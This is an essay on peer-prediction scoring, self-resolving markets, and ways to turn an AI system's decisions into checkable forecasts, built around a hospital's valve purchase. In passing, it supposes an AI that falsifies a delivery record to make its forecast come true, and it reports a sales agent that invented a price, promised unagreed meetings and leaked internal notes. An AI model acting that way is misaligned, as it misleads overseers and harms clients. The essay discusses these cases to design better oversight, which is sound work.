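Even forecasters who trust each other completely can have a reason to misreport. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. The first forecaster's signal is favorable, so this forecaster believes 70%. The second forecaster's signal will also be favorable with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. The second forecaster will then believe 70%, and otherwise 30%. The first forecaster therefore expects the second one's forecast to average

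0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30% ≈ 53%.

If the organizer scores the first forecaster against the second by squared error, the first expects the best score from reporting 53%. This hedges toward the 50% starting point because the second forecaster may not have seen any good news.

Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical argument for honesty by assuming that forecasters start with no idea which values are likely. Such forecasters have nothing to hedge toward, but real forecasters usually know a base rate.

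Hedging matters less when the second forecaster, whose forecast determines the payment, knows more. Scoring against a very well-informed second forecaster is almost as good as scoring against the outcome. If the second forecaster had 5 independent signals instead of one, the first forecaster's best report would be 60%. With 10 signals it would be 65%, and with 20 it would be 68%.

Another remedy is to let the reference person see the first report. If the reference person knows that the first signal was favorable, a second favorable signal raises their belief to 84%, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 50%. Their average belief is 0.58 × 84% + 0.42 × 50% ≈ 70%, which matches the first forecaster's belief. But the first forecaster can now influence the reference person by lying.

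*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which scoring one forecast against the next rewards false certainty. The first forecaster's signal leads to a belief of either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster has almost no information beyond the first one's report. If the first forecaster reports q and the second reports r, the first one's score is r ln q + (1 − r) ln (1 − q). A first forecaster who believes 49% and says so scores about −0.69. Falsely reporting 99% raises the score to about −0.06, because the second forecaster believes the report and repeats it, and the score is higher when both are nearly certain.

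More evidence reduces the advantage of this lie. If the second forecaster also had five independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the lie would score about −0.31 on average, still better than honesty. With ten signals, the lie would score −0.85, and honesty would score higher.

### A market that settles on its last report

Srinivasan and colleagues use this idea to design a self-resolving market, which never needs an outcome. It works as follows.

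1. The market opens with a public probability. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and each give their own probability once.
2. After every report, the organizer closes the market with a small fixed probability.
3. When the market closes, the last report, r, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k traders, including the final one, receive a flat fee.
5. Every earlier trader gets paid for moving the probability closer to r. A trader who moved it from p to q receives r ln (q/p) + (1 − r) ln ((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

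For example, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the last report is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The organizer could just as well sell contracts, and each Yes contract would pay 80 cents if the last report is 80%.

Traders too close to the end get a flat fee because they could easily mislead the final trader. Misleading the final trader is harder from at least k places earlier, because at least k further signals arrive in between. Traders don't know which group they are in because the market closes at random. Suppose k is 10 and the organizer wants about 50 scored traders. The organizer closes the market with probability 1/60 after each report, so each trader has about a 15% chance of getting the flat fee. The remaining chance of being scored gives the trader a reason to be accurate.

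The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs strong assumptions. Traders must start with the same beliefs about the event and about everyone's possible signals, reason perfectly, and care only about their expected payment. Their signals must be independent given the truth, so two traders can be wrong together only by chance. Every signal must be at least slightly informative, and none can be close to conclusive.

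Other equilibria remain. Traders can all repeat the same number regardless of what they know, though everyone scored after the first trader then earns nothing. They can also all swap Yes and No, which pays as well as honesty if the market opens at 50%. A variation pays traders sooner by scoring each one against a report a fixed number of places later, but if that number is even, traders who alternate between 0% and 100% can all earn unlimited amounts.

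Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered using such a market to judge whether one claim is relevant to another, and doubted that the assumptions would hold. They imagine two groups of traders who disagree about how the world works. If the final trader belongs to the first group and ignores the second group's reports, everyone in the second group is paid according to beliefs they reject, so they would do better by imitating the first group. Brown and McCormick suggest that the market might become little more than a token vote, the same method that had trouble settling the question about Zelensky's jacket. Anonymous trading is another risk, because one person could make the last k trades under different names.

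### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third prizes awarded by lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower numbers are better.

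| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Scoring people against superforecasters improved their central forecasts almost as much as scoring them against outcomes. Across the whole range, it produced about two thirds as much improvement, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

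This is good evidence that people work harder if they expect to be compared with better-informed judges. It is weaker evidence about equally skilled teams predicting each other. As Lehmann points out, participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, and so had little reason to hedge.

The second study used two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters each. In August 2020, they predicted US deaths from COVID-19 with no change in policy and under 13 hypothetical policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They forecast that the best combination, which included a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save just over 40,000 lives in 2020.

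Nobody can check that figure, but the forecasts that assumed no policy change can be compared with actual deaths. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The 2020 outcome was within their plausible range, near the 75th percentile, but the forecast error was more than twice the largest effect they were trying to estimate. The ranking of policies could still be right, since both forecasts in each comparison may have been too low by a similar amount, but the teams' agreement doesn't establish that.

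Later research supports some of the ranking. Forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a study of European regions also found that limits on large gatherings did little. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Most real orders, though, were less strict than the one the forecasters ranked. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

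Lehmann's review reports mixed results from experiments on other forms of peer prediction. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had online workers repeatedly play a very simple version and showed them the possible payments. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a group that received flat pay was more honest. The experiment was unusually favorable to flat pay because telling the truth took no effort.

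In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), participants guessed which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen. They could draw a marble from that box as a clue if they did an extra unpaid task. People paid for correct guesses did the most extra tasks, people paid according to their peers' answers did fewer, and people with flat pay did the fewest. Payments based on peers' answers can therefore encourage effort, though less than payments based on real outcomes do.

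Most experiments on Bayesian truth serum don't really test the scoring method, because researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximize their score without explaining how the score works. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it can be effective. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments (2013), people whose donations were real gave 44% of their earnings. People asked what they would hypothetically give said 77%, or 47% if they were told that the score rewarded truth. But that statement might have worked even without a scoring formula behind it. Another of their experiments is better evidence for the method itself, because participants received no such assurance and saw only their scores, yet gradually stopped claiming to recognize made-up names.

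There is even less evidence on markets that settle at their own prices. In a play-money experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn. A market that closed at random and settled at its final price was as accurate as an ordinary one, but so many participants failed the comprehension check that they may not have noticed the difference. Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three kinds of price-settled market with an ordinary one, with only 78 participants. The price-settled markets did slightly worse, and on yes/no questions they did no better than chance. Both experiments came before Srinivasan and colleagues' payment rule, so neither tested it.

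Forsell and colleagues (2019) found that a market on whether psychology studies would replicate predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices, and no participant objected. But the traders had expected real outcomes when they made their bets, so they had the ordinary incentive to predict the replications. The lack of objections suggests that people may accept such a settlement as fair, but the market's accuracy doesn't show that they would trade honestly if they knew about it in advance.

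### Checking a random sample

Organizers can often check a few items even when checking them all would be too expensive. Lehmann gives the example of asking people whether ten studies will replicate and then replicating only some of them. Forecasters still do best by being honest about all ten, as long as each study has some chance of being checked. The organizer can keep the expected reward constant by dividing each payment by the study's chance of being checked, as in the randomized decision markets.

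Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that adding peer prediction to such checks, so that people also have an incentive on the items nobody checks, can make matters worse. In their example, students grade each other's essays while teaching assistants check a few at random. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and grammar. Length may be a poor guide to quality, but every student sees the same length, so they can easily agree by grading on it.

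Suppose half the essays deserve to pass (all numbers here are invented). Reading an essay carefully takes effort worth 1 dollar to a student and gives the right grade 80% of the time. Grading by length takes no effort and gives the right grade 50% of the time, and students who do it always give an essay the same grade. A student earns 20 dollars for matching the grade of a teaching assistant, who is always right.

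If the instructor pays a flat amount for unchecked essays, careful reading raises a student's expected reward by 0.3 × $20 = $6 when the assistants check the essay. Careful reading is therefore worth the effort if they check more than 1/6 ≈ 17% of essays, whatever the other students do.

Now suppose the instructor pays 20 dollars for agreement with another student on each unchecked essay. Two careful students agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while two students who grade by length always agree, so the payment rewards the shortcut that the checks are meant to discourage. The assistants would have to check about 60% of essays before students did better by all reading carefully than by all grading by length.

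Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies whenever students could all earn higher rewards by coordinating on a low-effort signal than by reporting honestly, if there were no checks and careful reading took no effort. They show that, under mild conditions, this was true of every peer-prediction method they knew of that doesn't require knowing in advance how likely each signal is. Such a method can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

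The result depends on requiring honesty to be the most profitable equilibrium for everyone. In the example, careful reading is an equilibrium even without checks, because a student whose peers all read carefully expects 12.60 dollars for doing the same and only 10 dollars for grading by length. An instructor who could count on students to settle on that equilibrium would need no assistants, but relying on students not to notice an easier way to earn more seems unwise, especially over a whole term. Gao and colleagues also assume that payments cost nothing, which is more realistic for grades and points than for cash. They had used random checks with flat rewards in a large class for three years and reported that the system worked well.

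### What agreement can certify

Agreement is evidence that people are responding to something they have in common. If the truth is the only thing they could have in common, their agreement is strong evidence about it. Suppose two people each answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. When they agree, they are right 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 99% of the time.

Now suppose each is still right 90% of the time, but half of their errors come from a misleading source that they both read. When they agree, they are right only about 94% of the time. A majority vote among enough people who read that source would eliminate the independent mistakes but would still be wrong on the 5% of questions where the source misleads everyone. The AI resolvers that tended to be wrong on the same questions had this weakness.

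In a self-resolving market, a shared error can push the probability close to 100%. Suppose ten traders read the same news story, which has a 70% chance of being right, and each treats it as new evidence. The odds rise by a factor of 7/3 each time, so the probability goes from 50% to 99.98%. If the market closes near that level, every scored trader makes a profit, although the story justified only 70%.

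Paying for agreement also discourages anyone who notices a shared error from reporting it. Suppose a forecaster in the 2020 tournament had correctly expected 379,000 deaths but thought the other team would say 280,000. That forecaster would have earned more by reporting 280,000 under reciprocal scoring, but by reporting 379,000 if scored against the outcome.

Random checks can reveal such errors because they don't depend on what the other respondents believe. If an organizer checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds eight mistakes, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 4% and 15%, even if every respondent made the same mistakes. Nobody can check even one answer about the mask mandate, so the organizer has no comparable way to find out how often respondents make the same mistake.

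## Turning an AI decision into questions that can resolve

An AI system that picks a supplier gives no probability or date, so its choice can't be resolved as a forecast. But most decisions rest on claims about what will happen, and someone can write those claims down before the results come in.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy began doing this for its own decisions in 2016. The aim, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, was to pull out the implicit predictions behind its decisions so that staff could later check how accurate they were. Staff who recommend a grant can fill in a table with a probability, a prediction and a date, leaving a column blank for the result. One entry gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. Staff had made 2,850 of these predictions by March 2022, as Prieto (2022) reports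 in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

### Four questions about one purchase

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to choose who will supply 1,000 replacement valves for its ventilators. Two companies, A and B, have made offers. In early January 2027 the system picks A, because it expects A to deliver on time, send few faulty valves and cost less in the end, and because it thinks B is more likely to be late. Before anyone places the order, the hospital has the system turn each reason into a question with a probability. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

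| Question | Forecast | Resolver and source | Answer due | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: Will the hospital receive all 1,000 valves from A by 17:00 on March 31, 2027? | 90% | Stores clerk, from a count on arrival | March 31, 2027 | 10 minutes |
| Defects: If an engineer tests 200 of A's valves, chosen at random, will at most two fail? | 85% | Hospital engineer, from a pressure test | April 30, 2027 | 20 hours |
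| Cost: Will the hospital spend at most $300,000 on the order by December 31, 2027, including shipping and replacements? | 80% | Accountant, from the ledger | January 2028 | 2 hours |
| Rejected supplier: If the hospital also orders at least 100 valves from B by January 31, will B deliver them by March 31? | 70% | Stores clerk, from a count on arrival | March 31, 2027, or void | 10 minutes, or none |

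The defect question takes the longest to resolve, at six minutes per valve. Testing all 1,000 would take 100 hours, but a sample of 200 is nearly as useful. The sample would pass about 4% of the time if 3% of the batch is faulty, and about 94% of the time if 0.5% is faulty. The criteria also need a rule for what happens if fewer than 200 valves arrive.

If the hospital buys everything from A, the question about B is void. A small trial order from B would give some evidence, just as hiring a few of the rejected developers would in the earlier example.

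A question tests the decision only if its answer could have changed the choice. The hospital can ask the system what it would do if A had a 40% chance of delivering on time instead of 90%. If the system would still pick A, on-time delivery was not one of its real reasons, and a late delivery is little evidence against the choice.

Someone also has to find the answer. The charity evaluator GiveWell gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its estimate of a water program's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. By then, staff had not updated the estimate because they had too little new data, according to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). The hospital should therefore reserve the engineer's 20 hours when it places the order.

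None of the four questions covers whether a faulty valve will injure a patient, which is what the hospital cares about most. The hospital could add that question, but the answer would almost certainly be No with either supplier. If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 with A and 1 in 500 with B, a hospital that always bought from B would wait 500 years on average for the first injury. The hospital therefore has to use defects as a proxy for injuries, which is another example of the trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions also leave out the time nurses lose if A's valves are awkward to fit, and the possibility that a third company the system never considered would have been better than both.

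### Choosing a resolver

The clerk, the engineer and the accountant are good resolvers because they work from counts and records, and because, unlike many of UMA's voters, they have no stake in the answer. Many AI decisions, however, call for judgment. Software is a well-studied example. A change to a program can pass every automated test, and the maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, may still not want it.

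METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the two kinds of resolver, tests and maintainers. Four maintainers, who weren't told who had written what, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score and scaled the AI results to match. After this scaling, the share of AI changes that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

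The AI models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the tests clearly missed things maintainers cared about, and the maintainers were inconsistent too. Their standards may have changed since the original merges, and they reviewed without some of their usual tools. Even so, a single maintainer's rejection is weaker evidence than it looks. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check for one specific fix, so they can reject other valid ones, although METR found only one such rejection among 27 problems.

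Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to capture maintainers' judgment before the AI starts work. For its *FrontierCode 2.0* benchmark (2026), released in October, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. Some criteria are blocking, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other changes get a weighted score. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

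*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading method, which version 2.0 largely keeps. Automated tests check what the program does, other checks limit which files the AI may change, and language models judge readability and style. Maintainers write the criteria in advance but don't grade the AI's work themselves. The benchmark therefore measures whether a change meets those criteria, which is not quite the same as whether the maintainer would merge it, though it is close.

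In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the same output. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed a blocking criterion because the lines could end up in different places if someone later altered the function. Tests of the program's behavior would not have caught this.

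Each task writer also tries to pass the task with a deliberately bad solution, and to write a good solution that fails. The hospital could test its questions the same way. A supplier whose valves arrive on time, pass the pressure test and crack after 14 months would get a Yes on delivery, defects and cost. The hospital should probably add a question about failures within two years.

*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) proposes independent acceptance checks for platforms where AI agents serve a person's outside clients. The paper presents a design but no dataset or results. Before each test, the evaluators would decide what the agent must deliver, who verifies it, what evidence they use and how they handle exceptions. The agent's claim to have finished would need independent support. For a market report, software could check the calculations and experts could judge whether the sources support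 the conclusions. Someone would still have to compare the whole report with the client's request, because a report can pass many easy checks without answering the question.

The design also separates missing work from missing evidence. The agent has failed if a file is absent from the package it delivered, but if the evaluators forgot to save a record, they don't know whether the agent succeeded. At the hospital, an empty shelf on March 31 means A is late, but a gap in the paperwork may only mean the clerk was ill. There should have been a rule like this for the AI resolvers that answered No because their articles didn't mention an event.

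Resolvers should also publish their reasoning so that others can correct it. GiveWell reviews some grants two to three years after making them and compares the results with its original expectations. Twelve days after publishing *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), GiveWell found an error in one of the two reviews, rechecked both and corrected the page.

### One late delivery

Suppose A's valves arrive three weeks late. That alone doesn't show that the 90% forecast was wrong, since an outcome correctly given a 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. When a decision rests on several claims, it is normal for some of them to turn out false. If the three forecasts about A were independent, all three would come true only 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 61% of the time.

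A failure is still some evidence. Suppose the hospital had thought there was a 10% chance that the system was overconfident and that its 90% forecasts came true only 70% of the time. After one failure, it should raise that chance to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%.

That is a reason to watch the system more closely, but not to conclude that it chose badly.

A longer record is more informative. If the system gives each of 20 deliveries a 90% chance of arriving on time and the forecasts are right, five or more will be late only about 4% of the time. If the true chance is 70%, five or more will be late about 76% of the time. These figures assume the delays are unrelated, but a single port strike could cause all five.

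Such records build up slowly. Of the 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had scored as true or false, only eight had a probability above 90%. Prieto reports that slightly more than half of those eight came true, which presumably means five. If each had a 90% chance, five or fewer would come true only about 4% of the time, so even eight cases suggest overconfidence. The average Brier score for all the predictions was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. But staff usually scored their own predictions and may have been lenient.

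AI agents can be badly overconfident about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. An agent that predicted 77% every time would have an expected Brier score of (0.77 − 0.22)² + 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Another reason to ask for forecasts in advance is that agents tended to be better at telling successes from failures before they started than when they reviewed the finished work, although the difference was not always significant.

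Training can reduce the overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model state at each step of a task how likely it was to succeed, and rewarded it partly according to a Brier score. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The trained model could identify from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A purchasing system with that weakness might predict that valve orders often go wrong but fail to detect problems with a particular order.

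Without waiting for the outcome, the hospital can also judge how the system made its choice. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests agents that schedule meetings and negotiate purchases for a user, separately scores how much value the agent secures and whether it follows a competent process. The hospital could similarly check whether the system looked at A's delivery history and asked whether A had the valves in stock. This can expose a careless choice that happened to work out. It is less useful when the system follows the right steps but weighs the evidence badly, which only a record of outcomes is likely to reveal.

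### Decisions arrive unselected

Forecasting platforms choose questions partly because they will resolve. Bosse and colleagues kept only about 11% of their draft questions, but a hospital can't cancel most of its purchases just because they would be hard to check. The study's low annulment rate is therefore weak evidence of how many of a hospital's decisions anyone could check.

AI benchmarks have a similar bias. They have to run quickly and automatically, which limits them to clean tasks with definite answers, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Its author instead tried AI agents on three tasks from the author's own job and forecast when agents would succeed. One forecast gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to move a finished article onto two websites by the end of 2026. A task counts as done when the author would want to use the result. This criterion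 lets the forecasts cover messier work, but it also means a stranger couldn't resolve them reliably.

The hospital can reduce the selection problem by drawing 100 of the system's decisions at random and trying to turn each one into questions. Suppose 60 of them lead to questions that resolve, and 54 of those decisions turn out well. The success rate is 90% among the 60, but for all 100 it could be from 54% to 94%. Li and colleagues would keep the original 100 as the denominator and not report a complete score.

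Random sampling measures how many decisions are hard to check but doesn't make them easier to check, so it leaves much of this objection unanswered. Even when people choose their own predictions, the predictions often lack an answer when they come due. Of Open Philanthropy's 1,345 predictions that had come due by March 2022, staff had scored 55% as true or false. They had marked 115 as "Not Assessed" and had not yet scored the other 487, often because they were waiting to see whether to renew the grant.

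### Choices that change the result

Unlike a weather forecast, the hospital's decision could affect the outcome being forecast, because an order for 1,000 valves might overload A's factory. The hospital's questions allow for this because they are about what will happen if it buys from A, so the system should include the extra strain in its forecast.

A forecast that changes what people do is harder to score. If the system gives A only a 60% chance of delivering on time, a buyer may phone A every week until the valves arrive. If the calls lead A to deliver on time, the forecast looks too pessimistic, although it was useful. The hospital can deal with this by asking for a forecast that assumes a specified plan, such as weekly phone calls, and voiding the question if staff do something else.

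A system that also manages the order can make its own forecasts come true. It could pay for express shipping or record a half-empty crate as full, much as Polymarket traders paid a rapper to delete his tweets. The cost question would include the shipping bill, and the clerk's count would expose the half-empty crate. These precautions answer most of the objection for A, but they don't help with the comparison between A and B, because B never gets the whole order.

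### Harm outside the criteria

An agent can do well on every question and still cause damage that none of them covers. Li and colleagues retell an account by Wayne Liang, a co-founder of HeyGen, of an AI sales agent that stood in for him during parental leave. The agent quoted $4,800 a year for a plan that did not exist, promised clients meetings that nobody had agreed to, and sent one client internal notes. If the only question had been whether clients got a prompt reply, the agent might have done very well.

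ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, checks for this kind of damage by inspecting an agent's side effects. This works only if the testers control the starting state and every way it can change. A hospital doesn't have that much control, but it can limit what the system can do, for example by letting it choose from approved suppliers without letting it email them. FrontierCode's limits on which files an AI may change serve a similar purpose.

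The hospital could also ask whether its risk office will record any incident linked to the purchase by the end of 2027. That question covers harms nobody listed in advance, but only if someone notices them, connects them with the purchase and reports them. A No is therefore weak evidence that no harm occurred. This objection still applies wherever the hospital can neither restrict the system nor see what it did.

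### Facts and values

Suppose the valves arrive on time, work well and stay within budget, but the hospital then learns that A treats its workers badly. Some staff think the hospital should have paid more to buy from B, while others would rather spend the extra money on nurses. They may disagree about whether the system chose correctly even if they agree about every fact.

The hospital can settle part of this beforehand by adopting a policy, such as paying up to 5% more for a supplier that meets a named labor standard. An auditor can then check whether the system followed the policy. The hospital can also forecast someone's judgment. Open Philanthropy, for example, once gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years. The hospital could ask whether its purchasing committee will approve of the choice a year later.

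Both methods produce questions that can resolve, but the answers depend on who wrote the policy or sits on the committee. A system could learn to predict the committee's verdict very accurately even if the committee cared too little about workers or spent too much on valves. Better resolution criteria can't solve this problem, because the hospital still has to decide whose values count, and patients, nurses and the finance department may each want a different answer.

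## Rating how checkable an AI decision is

The hospital can work out what it will be able to check about one purchase. An organization that hands thousands of decisions to AI systems also needs to compare kinds of decisions, for example to learn whether it can check refunds better than hires. Several researchers have described what makes a task easy to verify, though mostly for other purposes.

### What existing accounts measure

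*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists 11 characteristics that matter when a person or an AI agent delegates a task. It distinguishes three that are easily confused. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to validate the result, reversibility is how far the effects can be undone, and subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. For example, an email to a client can't be undone, but anyone can check who received it. People may never agree on whether a draft logo is good, even though it is easy to throw away.

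They also propose "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a person or agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece suits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. This is a sensible way to check the pieces, but the overall decision can still be bad even if every piece passes. The hospital could verify the delivery, defects and cost of its valves without learning that a third supplier would have been better. Tomašev and colleagues also give no scale for verifiability and no cut-off for "too costly".

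The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy are mainly interested in which tasks AI systems can learn. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that a task is easier to train for if people agree on what a good solution is and if the check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely, and can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. Karpathy's shorter list, in *Verifiability*, requires that a system be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

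These are good criteria for training but too strict for oversight. The valve purchase fails most of them because the hospital has to wait three months for the delivery and can't repeat the purchase, but it can still find out whether the valves arrived. Neither author offers a way to score a task. Wei does note that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of tests, and this applies directly to oversight. A rating therefore applies to a decision together with the arrangements for checking it.

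The arrangements for checking include the people who do it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check its output. Checking effort has diminishing returns. In one version of the model, the share of AI errors the worker catches is 1 − 1/(1 + αs), where s is effort and α is skill at checking, so if some amount of effort catches half the errors, doubling it catches two thirds.

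The model's main result is that small differences between workers can produce completely different behavior. Huang and colleagues use illustrative values in which the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks, the AI system succeeds at 65%, and a success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the worker's expected payoff from the task's outcome by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units. A worker who is too bad at checking for it to be worth any effort delegates nothing if doing the task by hand takes 1.3 units of effort, but delegates everything and checks nothing if it takes 1.5 units. The employer values a success at 26 units more than a failure and gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. When the worker delegates everything, the employer therefore loses 2.6 units per task from the extra failures and saves 0.45 units from the reduced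 effort.

So someone who could easily check a decision may not do so because it isn't worth their while. Huang and colleagues apply their model to real data as an illustration, but the model rates workers rather than kinds of decision.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a scoring procedure, a framework for project teams. A team rates each task on how well defined it is, how feasible the output is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI system has done on that type of task. A table converts the four ratings into one of four levels of autonomy or a ban on using AI. Low verifiability keeps a task at the lowest level, where the AI system only assists a person, however well the system has performed. If errors would also be serious, the team can't use AI for the task.

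Bara hasn't tested the framework in the field. Its weakness for rating checkability is that its three grades of verifiability have only short descriptions, such as "verifiable with effort" for the middle one. Two managers could easily grade the same task differently and couldn't use the framework to settle who was right.

### Six quantities to measure

Forecasting platforms keep records of what happened to their questions, so they can replace ratings of "low, medium or high" with counts. An organization could do the same for its AI system's decisions. The following list is one reasonable way to do this, not a published standard.

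| Quantity | How to measure it | A comparable figure from forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean resolutions | Share of cases that resolve on time and by the stated criteria, without a dispute or annulment | Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions |
| Agreement among resolvers | Two people judge the same cases separately, with a correction for chance | Two AI agents agreed on about 95% of questions |
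| Cost | Staff time per resolution | 13 minutes for an expert with AI assistance |
| Delay | Time from the decision to the outcome | About three months or less in one study, decades for many Metaculus questions |
| Outcomes observed | Share of cases in which anyone learns what happened | Usually none for the rejected options in a decision market |
| Comparable cases | Number of similar decisions per year | About 520 questions to tell a 70% forecaster from a 60% one |

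The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5% of refunds as mistakes, choosing them by rolling dice. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of refunds. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 for the dice rollers and 1 for reviewers who always agree. Reviewers who each mark 5% of refunds and agree 95% of the time have a κ of only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ 0.47, because they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. The two AI agents in the table have a higher κ, about 0.89, assuming each answered No about 71% of the time.

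Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes. Both agents ran the same model with the same prompt, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. A better pair of resolvers would use different sources or methods.

### What wrong labels cost

Suppose a resolver records the wrong outcome with probability e, whether the true outcome is a success or a failure. If an AI system really succeeds in a share q of cases, the resolver records successes in a share

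q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + q(1 − 2e).

The recorded gap between two systems is therefore only (1 − 2e) times the real gap, while the random variation stays about the same. The number of cases needed to detect a gap is proportional to (variation / gap)², so it grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Share of outcomes recorded wrongly | Growth in the number of cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
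| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

With the same statistical settings as in the earlier forecasting examples, distinguishing a system that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time takes about 280 cases per system if every label is correct. That rises to about 350 if 5% of the labels are wrong and about 830 if 20% are. If 50% are wrong, the labels are effectively random, and no number of cases is enough.

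The formula underestimates how many cases are needed when failures are rare. If one system fails 2% of the time and another 4%, telling them apart takes about 900 cases each with perfect labels and about 2,700 with 5% errors. That is three times as many, compared with the 1.2 times the formula gives. With those errors, most of the recorded failures would be the resolver's mistakes. Comparing probability forecasts can also take more questions than the formula gives. In the earlier example, the same 5% error rate nearly tripled the number needed.

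If errors favor one system, for example because a reviewer is more lenient towards the one that writes more confidently, a larger sample only makes the organization surer of the wrong answer.

An organization can estimate the error rate e by having an expert recheck a random sample, or by planting known errors among the cases, which Bara suggests as a test of reviewers. Counting disagreements takes less work but is less reliable. Two resolvers who each err independently at rate e disagree on 2e(1 − e) of cases. The two AI agents disagreed on about 5% of questions, which would imply an error rate of 2.4% each. But an expert who rechecked 100 of the final answers found four mistakes, even though a tiebreaker had already settled the disagreements. With so few mistakes, the difference could be chance, but it could also arise if both agents made the same errors, which counting disagreements would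 miss.

If successes and failures are equally common and two resolvers err independently at rate e, then their kappa is κ = (1 − 2e)². The number of cases needed is multiplied by 1/κ, so a κ of 0.5 doubles it.

### When experts are the only resolvers

Some decisions can be checked only against expert opinion, because there is nothing to count and no outcome to wait for. How much experts agree then limits what we can learn about the AI system. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into this limit in *TASTE* when they tested whether AI models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

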